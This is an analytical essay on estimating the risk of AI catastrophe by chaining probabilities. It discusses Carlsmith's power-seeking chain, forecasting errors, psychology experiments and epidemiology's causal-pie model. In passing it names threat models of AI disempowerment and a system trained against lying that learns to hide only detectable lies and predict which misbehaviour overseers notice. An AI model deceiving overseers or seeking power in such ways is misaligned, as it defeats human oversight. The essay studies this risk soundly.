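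In the ten sets of figures for Carlsmith's chain, the probability of disempowerment, given that the first four steps come true, averages 52%. Kokotajlo gave those four steps together a 47% chance and Garfinkel gave them 1.8%. If the steps do come true, a reader who began by trusting all ten sets equally should trust Kokotajlo's about 26 times as much as Garfinkel's. Adjusting the trust in all ten this way raises the reader's probability of disempowerment from 52% to 71%.

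No reviewer has changed any figure in this calculation. A reader who enters 52% for the fifth step is in effect still trusting people whose predictions have failed. The size of the correction depends on the reader's initial trust. Someone who started with very little confidence in Kokotajlo and Lifland would end up well below 71%.

### When failures provoke a response

The dependence discussed so far has mostly raised the estimate, but what Carlsmith calls a corrective feedback loop could lower it. After an AI system causes serious harm, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and engineers might change how they work. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

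Suppose there is a 60% chance of a serious but contained AI accident. If it happens, people respond, and the probability of a later catastrophe is 10%. If it doesn't, they remain complacent, and the probability is 25%. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 16%, of which 6 points come from catastrophes that follow an accident and 10 points from those without an earlier accident to warn people. Someone who multiplies 60% by 16% to find the chance of an accident followed by a catastrophe gets 9.6% instead of 6%. The covariance is minus 3.6 points, so ignoring the dependence overstates the risk from this chain.

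Carlsmith gives several reasons why the response might fail. AI could advance too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes. Repairs could also be superficial. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems would better predict which misbehaviour people will notice, so accidents might become rarer even if the underlying problem had not improved. Some developers might also carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or fear losing to a competitor. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem decades later.

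An accident is also evidence about the people involved. One LessWrong commenter imagines a development team that notices and fixes three problems, one after another. Each fix makes the system safer in one respect. But the team also failed to prevent all three problems, which suggests it is less likely to prevent a fourth.

An early failure can reduce the later danger by prompting a response, but it can also reveal that the danger was greater than we thought. Which effect is larger may depend on how bad the failure is. A small accident followed by a strong response mostly suggests that the later steps are less likely, while the trillion-dollar failure in Carlsmith's fourth step mostly suggests that they are more likely. His figures for that step and the next already allow for warnings and people's response to them, so lowering his total further because of corrective feedback risks counting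 that feedback twice.

### Froolow's simulation

*Dissolving AI risk*, a 2022 essay by the health economist Froolow, argues that people overestimate the risk of AI catastrophe because they neglect their uncertainty about each step. It uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations even though the average estimate of their number is high. The average can be five billion even when there is a 50% chance that there are none.

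Froolow surveyed 42 readers of Alexander's blog and two forums. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain, but Froolow dropped the 2070 deadline, excluded catastrophes in which people misuse an AI they control, and assumed that somebody had already invented AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

For each question, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Froolow summarised the products with an average of 1.6%.

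The products cluster at the low end because a high answer can't offset a low one when we multiply them. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%. Even a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%, because multiplying by a probability can't increase it.

Uncertainty about independent steps lowers the median of their product but not the mean. Suppose the right probability for each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. For any number of independent factors, the mean of the product equals the product of the means.

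In Froolow's data, the ordinary averages, which a commenter had asked for, multiply to 9.74%, close to the 9.65% ordinary mean of the simulated products. Froolow attributed the small difference to missing answers. The figures of 18.7% and 1.6% are so far apart because both use the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. Answers very close to 0% or 100% therefore have much more influence than they would in an ordinary average.

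For most decisions the ordinary mean is the one to use. A commenter on the essay describes a bet that you win only if a fair coin and a biased coin both land heads. The biased coin has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, and the two are equally likely. Your chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, so you should accept the bet if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to turn it down.

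Froolow replied that the whole distribution matters more than any single average, and compared the problem to house fires. If a builder tells a homeowner that houses wired by a certain bad electrician have a 50% chance of catching fire each year and the rest only 1%, the homeowner should first find out who wired theirs. This is a good reason to investigate which steps separate safe worlds from dangerous ones, but it doesn't make the present risk 1.6%.

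The essay also assumes that answers to different questions are independent, the same assumption that failed for Carlsmith's reviewers. Another commenter imagines two forecasters, Aida, who gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either forecaster gives a mean total of only 2.6%, because most draws mix their answers into a position that neither holds.

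Froolow tested this by multiplying each respondent's own answers. The mean of those products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% when the computer mixed answers from different respondents. Froolow accepted that the mixing might have cut the result by about half, but did not consider this a fatal flaw when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. The average for Carlsmith's reviewers fell by nearly the same proportion, from 10.6% to 5.6%, when their answers were combined step by step.

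The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised it from 1.6% to around 7%. Nearly every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6%. Froolow thought their intuition about how probabilities multiply had misled them, but much of the gap came from the choice of average and from splitting up each respondent's answers.

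### Granting the first two premises

Carlsmith's first two steps, affordable APS systems and strong incentives to build them, now seem to have come true. If we grant both, his remaining figures multiply to 9.9%, nearly twice his original total. The same change raises Kokotajlo's product from 44% to 63% and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.7%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave an 85% chance that the systems would arrive within the forecast period, so almost two-thirds of his 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe came from the possibility that they would not. If they do arrive, his risk estimate is 90%.

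At the end of 2026, the premise about incentives is close to certain, because companies compete to build and sell AI agents that make plans and carry out long tasks for their users. In an argument over Carlsmith's 80% estimate for it, one LessWrong commenter offered to bet that the premise was already true, with a billion dollars of annual spending as the test. Another replied that a different kind of system might be more competitive by the time people could build full APS systems, but still put the premise at 90% to 95%.

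The timelines premise is mostly met. AI systems plan, and they outperform the best people at some of the work Carlsmith had in mind, including parts of scientific research and computer security. Strategic awareness is still open to argument. When asked, a system can describe what it would gain by acquiring power, but it is harder to establish that it uses this knowledge in its own plans. Someone who gave 90% to the first premise and 95% to the second, and kept Carlsmith's figures for the rest, would get an overall risk of 8.4%.

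Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty already assumes that the first two premises are true, so learning that they are true is no reason by itself to revise it. But when and how they came true could be a reason to revise the later figures. An early arrival leaves less time for alignment research and more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. On the other hand, a LessWrong commenter argues that today's language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, and so inherit some restraint about seizing power. If that is right, and the restraint lasts, the systems that met the premise are safer than the ones Carlsmith imagined.

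The case for revising estimates is stronger for people surprised by events, such as Wallace, who put the probability of the timelines step at 10%, and Garfinkel, who put it at 30%. They may not have fully imagined a world in which their picture of AI was wrong.

The same issue arises for a reader who at first trusts all ten people equally. After the reader grants two premises, the average risk is 19% if the reader still trusts everyone equally and 26% if the reader gives more weight to those who thought the premises likely.

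The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* provides some evidence on whether this shift of trust is justified. It examines the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

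If AronT is right, we should now trust the experts more about the later steps, and they were also the more worried group. But across all 38 questions, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and how much existential risk they expected. This is an imperfect test of the argument because many of the questions covered other subjects, such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and someone could be wrong about those but right about AI. Still, predicting that AI would do well in a mathematics competition is very different from predicting that people will lose control of it, so the rise from 19% to 26% is probably too large.

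## How people misjudge events that are split into steps or routes

People who know the chain rule can still put poor estimates into it, and Yudkowsky thinks their errors mostly make the result too low. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had survived four of them. Silver's estimates for the remaining two stages implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky called the forecast a clear instance of the multiple-stage fallacy.

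Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the last two stages as they looked in August, without asking what he would believe about Trump after four successes. Even someone who asks that question may adjust too little, because people seem to revise their beliefs less for an imagined surprise than for a real one. Reaching the markets' 74% also takes figures like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in August. People who have read a lot about overconfidence are therefore especially likely to choose something nearer 50%. A sceptic who wants a low total can also always add more stages.

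The comparison with the markets is not quite fair to Silver. His 25% was conditional only on Trump surviving four stages, while people betting in March also knew how easily he had survived them. If Silver had used 74% for the last two stages together, his original total would have risen only from 1.6% to 4.6%. The first four stages account for most of the low total, and Yudkowsky grants that a low starting probability might not have been crazy.

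### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, or freezing people after death in the hope that someone can later revive them, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and said it left out both conditional probabilities and other routes.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, as a footnote had explained. For example, he doubted that simulating a frozen person's brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and he gave the obvious one, reviving the body itself, less than 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had chosen in advance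 the probability at which he would sign up for cryonics.

Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine a series of surprises properly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post shows how this could have affected the cryonics estimate. On Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and staying frozen successfully. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also reduce most of the later dangers. Nobody can search for every such explanation when setting about 30 probabilities.

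Kaufman still thinks that splitting an event into steps is usually a good way to predict it. He points to companies that predict what share of people will complete a purchase by estimating the share who get through each stage. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the overall share. But a company can measure how many of the people who reach each stage go on to the next, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier stages, and nobody has to imagine being surprised by an earlier result. There are no such counts for the steps towards an AI catastrophe.

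Another commenter, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters split up questions all the time. This suggests that splitting up questions is compatible with good forecasting, but not that it made them good forecasters. Several people also objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss a list of stages without finding a mistake in it. Kaufman's case supports their objection, since Yudkowsky had accused him of an error that he had taken care to avoid.

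### Does the number of steps decide the answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answers will drift towards 50% and the product of those answers towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares fears that it mostly reflects the number of steps in the argument.

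Soares suspected he had the same bias. After getting 77% from three steps, he predicted that using six would give a lower figure. He then quickly wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

If someone's probabilities are consistent, adding steps cannot lower the total, because the new steps only divide up an old one. Someone who gives an event an even chance and splits it into six equally likely steps has to give each step 89%. Soares argues that the later steps should get such high figures because the future usually surprises us, so if the first steps on someone's list happen as described, the thinking behind the list was probably right about the rest too.

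The evidence that this bias affected Carlsmith is mixed. Soares' total fell by eight percentage points when he used more steps, but he expected it to. Carlsmith's three-step estimate was slightly lower than his six-step one, and its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% do not cluster around 50%. His reviewers' products for the same six steps ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares' 69%, so the number of steps did not determine their answers. It may still have lowered some of them, as Garfinkel and Kokotajlo suspected it had lowered theirs.

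Carlsmith replies that some arguments do need many separate things to be true. One example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts is the right way to judge this. Other arguments only seem to have many parts, because one underlying fact would make most of them true. Carlsmith thinks the estimator should then make that fact a premise. In Trump's case, it might be that he was a very effective campaigner.

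Some invented numbers show how much this could have changed Silver's result. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a very effective campaigner, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he wasn't, with a 40% chance of surviving each stage. Each stage considered alone then has a 50% chance, as Silver said. But the chance of surviving all six is 11%, and once Trump has survived four, his chance of surviving the last two is 72%, very close to what the markets gave.

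Almost all of that 11% comes from the possibility that Trump was an effective campaigner, but Carlsmith notes that the estimate must also include cases where Trump won without being effective. For AI, Carlsmith suggests that the common factor might be very fast progress, general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general. He doubts that any such factor links all the steps. For instance, the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives. He also thinks the argument needs at least two or three distinct claims however it is worded, since AI has to arrive and people then have to fail to control it.

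### Experiments with compound events

Much of what psychologists have found about how people judge compound events seems to contradict Yudkowsky. The best-known results show that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions, which are events that need several things to happen.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe the choices with bags of marbles:

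| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

The person puts the marble back after each draw. Most people preferred the first bet to the second, and the second to the third, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the probability of a single draw and do not adjust it enough. Their estimates therefore stay too high when they start from 90% and too low when they start from 10%. The same habit would make people overestimate the chance that a plan succeeds, since every stage must succeed, and underestimate the chance that a nuclear reactor fails, since the failure of any essential part can cause it.

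People sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, which it can never be. Tversky and Kahneman described an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda who cared about social justice. More than 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that this error occurs in over 80% of answers for some pairs of events and in 10% or less for others. It is most common when one event is unlikely, the other is likely, and the two go together.

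These findings matter when an estimator's intuitive probability is higher than the product of the step probabilities, as Garfinkel's was. He suspected that the error was in the steps, but the experiments suggest that his intuition could have been too high instead.

### From intuition to multiplication

In most of these experiments, people had to combine the probabilities in their heads, whereas someone making a chain estimate can use a calculator. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) showed students samples of marbles from several boxes, then asked how likely it was that two marbles from different boxes would have particular colours. When the students worked from memory, their answers were on average 20 percentage points too high. When their own estimates for the separate boxes stayed on the screen, the error fell to 8 points.

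Many students seemed to average the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one, instead of multiplying them. If the chances are 50% and 80%, and the lower one gets four-fifths of the weight, this gives 56%, while the right answer is 40%. More practice with the boxes did not eliminate the error in the first experiment. At the end of the second, six of the 20 students who could see their estimates still rated pairs as more likely than one of their parts on more than 90% of trials. Multiplying the figures would remove this error, but it would not correct errors in the figures themselves.

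The psychological evidence on that point is more favorable to Yudkowsky. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave upper or lower limits that they were 90% sure the true figures would not pass. A second group saw the first group's median limits and gave the odds that the true figure did not pass each one. If the groups had agreed, the odds would have been nine to one. The second group's median odds were three to one, or 75%, which proved too cautious when checked against the true figures. Multiplying six steps together gives 53% if each is put at 90%, but 18% if each is put at 75%.

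The first group in that experiment was overconfident, so people do not always shade their answers towards the middle. Whether they do depends partly on how they are asked. But people making a chain estimate have to give probabilities, as the second group did.

Costello and Watts have a model that produces both timid steps and inflated conjunctions. They suppose that people judge an event by recalling a sample of cases and counting how often it happened, but sometimes misread a case. If the true probability is P and people misread a fraction d of the cases, the average estimate is:

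(1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. The table shows the results of the simplest version of the model for six independent, equally likely steps, assuming that people misread one case in ten.

| True probability of each step | Correct total | Multiplying the estimated steps | Estimating the whole event directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 30% | 53% |
| 70% | 12% | 8% | 19% |
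| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 10% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a total that is much too low when each step is very likely, and intuition does better. Multiplying is closer to the truth when the steps are less likely, because intuition is then far too high. The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a better objection to a chain of nearly certain steps than to a chain of doubtful ones. These results come from a model of memory, and since nobody has memories of AI systems taking power, the errors in real AI forecasts may differ.

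### Missing routes and the reverse error

People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, showed two groups of mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to estimate how many failures in 100 belonged to each branch. One group saw seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". The other group saw the diagram with three branches missing, so failures from those causes should have moved into "all other problems". The first group's answers implied that this branch should then hold about 44 failures, but the second group put only about 22 there, even though any mechanic would know the missing causes.

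Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this shortfall. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important. Any of these could affect readers of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe. This is an "all other problems" branch, which the experiments suggest people tend to make too small.

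The researchers found an opposite effect when they split one branch into two, as people then gave the same causes more importance. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler made this part of a general theory of judgement, in which people find a possibility more probable when someone unpacks it into particular cases. People may therefore think "an AI catastrophe" less likely than "an engineered plague, a seized power grid, a coup or any other catastrophe caused by AI", although both describe the same event.

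Listing routes can also inflate a calculation. If a disaster has ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the probability that at least one happens is just under 10%. Someone who feels uneasy writing 1% and puts 5% for each route gets 40%. In the extreme case Soares describes, where people assign 50% to everything, six routes give a total of 98%.

The multiple-stage fallacy, which understates the chance of success by splitting it into many steps, can also be described as overstating the chance of failure by listing many routes to it. Kaufman's cryonics estimate listed things that might go wrong, any one of which would be enough to cause failure, so it was both a list of routes to failure and a chain of steps to success. His first version had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later decided was too high and corrected. As a simple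 check, Kaufman notes that someone who gives a country a 50% chance of going to war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China has contradicted themselves, unless they think the country would only ever fight both at once.

As with chains, intuition tends to err in the other direction. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone. A list of routes can thus correct an intuition that is too low or replace it with a total that is too high, depending on whether the estimator is willing to write down very small numbers. Writers often give no numbers. They may just say that there are many ways for AI to go wrong and leave readers to judge the risk by the length of the list.

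### Robins's eleven claims

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published an estimate of the chance of AI doom that rose from 2.76% to 17.42% in 14 months. The estimate uses the podcaster Liron Shapira's list of eleven arguments against AI doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that intelligence leads to moral goodness. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) assigned these arguments probabilities and calculated a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

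Robins then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were sceptical, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials did not seem worried. These discounts multiply to 0.09, so, as a commenter pointed out, the answer could never exceed 9%, however likely Robins thought the eleven claims were.

Robins's discounts have the same faults that critics find in chains. Robins treated them as separate, but superforecasters presumably knew about the failed predictions of doom, so the first two discounts partly count the same evidence twice. Robins also called the discounts Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them, when a Bayes factor should multiply the odds. Using the odds would have made the result about one percentage point higher. Another commenter noted that the 0.12% Robins quoted as the superforecasters' view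 came from a study that had deliberately recruited sceptics.

Eleven days later Robins raised the total to 3.38%, after becoming more pessimistic about whether AI would be safe by default. In an interview with Shapira, published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins reduced the discounts and raised the total again, to 8%. Shapira doubts that anyone should multiply the claims. He says he did not define them precisely enough to treat them as independent events, and that a realistic version might need 11,000 claims.

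In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) gets 42.22% from the claims. He now thinks AGI will almost certainly come by 2040 and has less faith that intelligence makes AI moral, but he is more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous system in time. He has dropped two of the discounts, arguing that most failed prophecies of doom came from people with little connection to science, and that developers and officials either missed the danger or have since begun to warn of it. He replaces the third with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%, which produces the 17.42% in the title.

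Most of the increase comes from changing the discounts. The new answers to the claims would give only 3.8% with the old discounts, while the original answers from 2025 would have given 12.8% with the new average. One problem with that average is that the superforecasters' 0.88% is the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and Robins is estimating a different event.

The 42% also combines two routes. About 33 points come from a misaligned superintelligence that tries to take over and that nobody stops. The other 9 come from cases where AI is not hostile or people manage to align it, in which Robins gives a 20% chance that things still go badly. A reader who took the eleven claims as a single series of steps would miss this second route.

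### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, to estimate the chance that transformative AGI arrives, not the chance that it causes a catastrophe. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so great progress, or even a superhuman system that costs more than human labor, would not qualify. They multiply ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones, and get 0.4%.

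| Step by 2043 | Probability | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Close for work on computers, less so for physical work |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% | Met where a computer can check the results |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Met for many tasks on computers |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | Not met |
| Huge growth in chips and power | 46% | Under way |
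| No derailment by regulation | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | None so far |

A commenter on the forum version of the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* calls its case unnecessarily conjunctive, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, very efficient algorithms could run on expensive chips, and very cheap chips could run inefficient algorithms. The commenter compares the mistake to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above its own average. That gives a chance of one in 32, when the right answer is one in two.

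One of the two forecasters replied that they had not made this mistake, because their probabilities were conditional. Some of those probabilities would otherwise have been far lower, since the forecasters expected progress in AI to speed up the later steps. This answers the objection that they ignored dependence, but not the separate objection about compensation. A world in which AI costs $40 an hour and still transforms the economy fails the third step, however carefully someone conditions that step's probability. The commenter did concede that the essay's cost estimates allow for algorithms much better than the brain.

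The reply also attributes the 0.4% to uncertainty about the future, and suggests that the critic is the one being confident. That is close to what Soares warns about. The ten figures multiply to about the same total as ten steps at 58% each. None of those steps looks extreme, yet together they imply more than 99% confidence that transformative AGI will not arrive in time. This confidence is justified if all ten steps really are necessary, but the estimate is too low if some can fail and the result can still occur.

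Events since 2023 have gone against the forecast. In 2026 Robins described a huge improvement in AI agents over the previous year and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. If the first three steps are now treated as certain, the other seven give 10%, which is 26 times the original total. Treating those three as certain is too generous at present, because they include learning and doing physical work. But the calculation also leaves the later probabilities unchanged, although AI that does much of the research on robots and chips should make both more likely.

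The risk of regulation may have grown. Robins reports that the US government temporarily restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the government to help control the pace of progress. Even if the first five steps were certain, the five about derailment would limit the total probability to 38%, and three years of rapid progress have tested those five the least.

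## The sufficient-cause model in epidemiology

A chain estimate covers one route to a disaster. A list of routes covers more of the ways it could happen, but can count the same danger twice because routes often share conditions. Epidemiologists face a similar problem, since diseases usually have many causes that work in different combinations. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that represents these combinations with AND and OR.

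### Component causes and sufficient sets

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduce the model with a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the power line is intact, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change. The switch, the power, the wiring and the bulb are component causes, and together they make up a sufficient set. The set is minimal, meaning that the light would fail if any one component were missing.

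The components need not act at the same time. Suppose a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later they slip on an icy path and break a hip. The old injury and the ice belong to the same set, perhaps along with the person's shoes, a strong wind and the lack of a handrail. Blocking any one of them would have prevented this fracture, so people can prevent some cases of a disease without knowing all its causes.

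Most diseases have more than one sufficient set of causes, and epidemiologists draw each set as a pie with a slice for each cause. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2020), in *Educational note*, use heart attacks as an example. A younger woman's heart attack may result from a set that includes smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man's may result from a set that includes neither.

Suppose a disease has three sufficient sets of causes: A with B, A with C, and D with E. Anyone who has all the causes in one set falls ill. A cause is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set. A is not necessary here, because people can also fall ill through D and E, but it would be if the first two sets were the only ones. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich et al., 2020) gives the tuberculosis bacterium as an example of a necessary cause. Every sufficient set for tuberculosis includes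 the bacterium and at least one other cause.

In Rothman's model a complete set always produces the outcome, so causes that produce it only some of the time must be an incomplete set. The winter traveller missed the flight on only 60 of the 120 mornings with snow and a late train, so those two causes were not sufficient. On the other 60 mornings something else was missing, perhaps a long queue at security. Smoking likewise causes lung cancer only in smokers who also have certain genes or past experiences. Rothman and Greenland say that most of the components in a biological set are usually unknown, and sometimes all of them are.

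The philosopher J. L. Mackie had described the same structure a decade earlier, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were sufficient together. It could not have caused the fire alone, since the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. It was also not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have set the house on fire instead. Mackie called this an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The full list of ways for the house to catch fire has the form "ABC or DEF or GHI", and so on, where each group of letters is one sufficient set of conditions.

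Carlsmith's six steps together are roughly one of the possible sufficient causes of AI catastrophe. All six must occur for catastrophe to happen by his route, but a step is necessary for catastrophe in general only if every other route also requires it.

Mackie also gives an example of a component that belongs to two sets. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. The team loses the player's runs, and the substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune would have been enough to lose the match, so preventing only one of them would not have saved the team, but preventing the injury would have.

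### Synergy and antagonism

Two components have synergy when some cases need both, so they belong to the same sufficient set. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in a history of such concepts, trace this definition to the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen. He used the term "antagonism" for when one factor can block an effect that the other would have had alone. For example, one drug may make a patient's blood dangerously acidic and another dangerously alkaline. Either drug alone might kill the patient, but a careful combination might be harmless.

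Greenland and Charles Poole later extended the term "antagonism" to cases in which a person would get a disease from either of two factors alone. Whichever factor acts first causes the disease, so the other cannot. Separate routes to human extinction compete in the same way, because extinction can happen only once.

Pearce and Greenland illustrate synergy with invented figures for smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. The table gives the number of cases among 1,000 people over ten years.

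| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 5 |
| Smokers | 10 | 35 |

Asbestos alone adds 4 cases to the background of 1, and smoking alone adds 9. If they simply added up, there would be 14 cases among people with both exposures, but there are 35. Suppose that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and that nobody who would get it from smoking alone would also get it from asbestos alone. The 35 cases then divide as follows:

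| Components needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Neither smoking nor asbestos | 1 |
| Asbestos but not smoking | 4 |
| Smoking but not asbestos | 9 |
| Both | 21 |

If these 1,000 people had never smoked, 30 of the 35 cases would not have happened, which is 86%. If they had never met asbestos, 25 of the 35 would not have happened, which is 71%. (The article prints 61% for asbestos, but its own counts give 71%.)

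### Attributable fractions above 100%

The attributable fraction of a cause is the share of the risk that would disappear without it. In this example, the fractions for smoking and asbestos add up to 157%, but removing both exposures would prevent 34 of the cases, or 97%. The sum is too large because it counts the 21 joint cases twice. Those cases required both exposures, so removing either one would have prevented them.

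This has misled scientists. In the 1970s a paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancer. According to Rothman and Greenland, some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The 40% may well have been too high, but this argument does not show that, because a single case of cancer can be due to smoking, diet and a person's job.

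The sum of attributable fractions has no upper limit. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source, and gives no light if any one is missing. *The causal pie model* (Wensink et al., 2014) describes this as 500% causality. Every step in a chain estimate likewise has an attributable fraction of 100% for that route, so Carlsmith's six steps add up to 600%. Someone who attributes 90% of the risk from AI to reckless competition between companies therefore need not disagree with someone who attributes 90% to the difficulty of alignment. They would disagree only if they thought the catastrophe could happen without one of the two.

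### How partners make a cause look strong or weak

Suppose a disease needs both A and B. If 5% of people have B, then giving everyone A makes 5% of them ill. If 50% have B, it makes 50% of them ill. A works the same way in both populations, but its effect appears ten times as large in the second because B is more common there.

Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and thinks it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, thinks it comes from the diet. Each farmer has identified a real component cause, but only the one that varied on their farm.

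A cause can also become stronger over time without itself changing. If AI systems tend to pursue goals their makers did not intend, that tendency might do little harm while few systems control anything important, but much more once many do. Low harm in the earlier period would then be poor evidence that harm will stay low.

When people can't remove a cause, they may be able to reduce its harm by removing another cause it acts with. This works less well if the cause can act with many others. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), by Tyler VanderWeele and Mirjam Knol, reports on a study of lung cancer patients at Massachusetts General Hospital that examined smoking and a variant on chromosome 15. Of the extra risk to people who smoked and had the variant, about 51% came from smoking independently of the variant, 48% required both, and less than 1% came from the variant alone. Without smoking,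 the variant would do almost no harm, but removing the variant would prevent only about half of the harm from smoking, because smoking also acts with other causes.

The difficulty grows with the number of causal partners. Suppose everyone has factor A, which causes a disease when combined with any one of four partners. Each partner is present in 30% of people, independently of the others.

| Partners removed | People who fall ill |
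|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| One | 66% |
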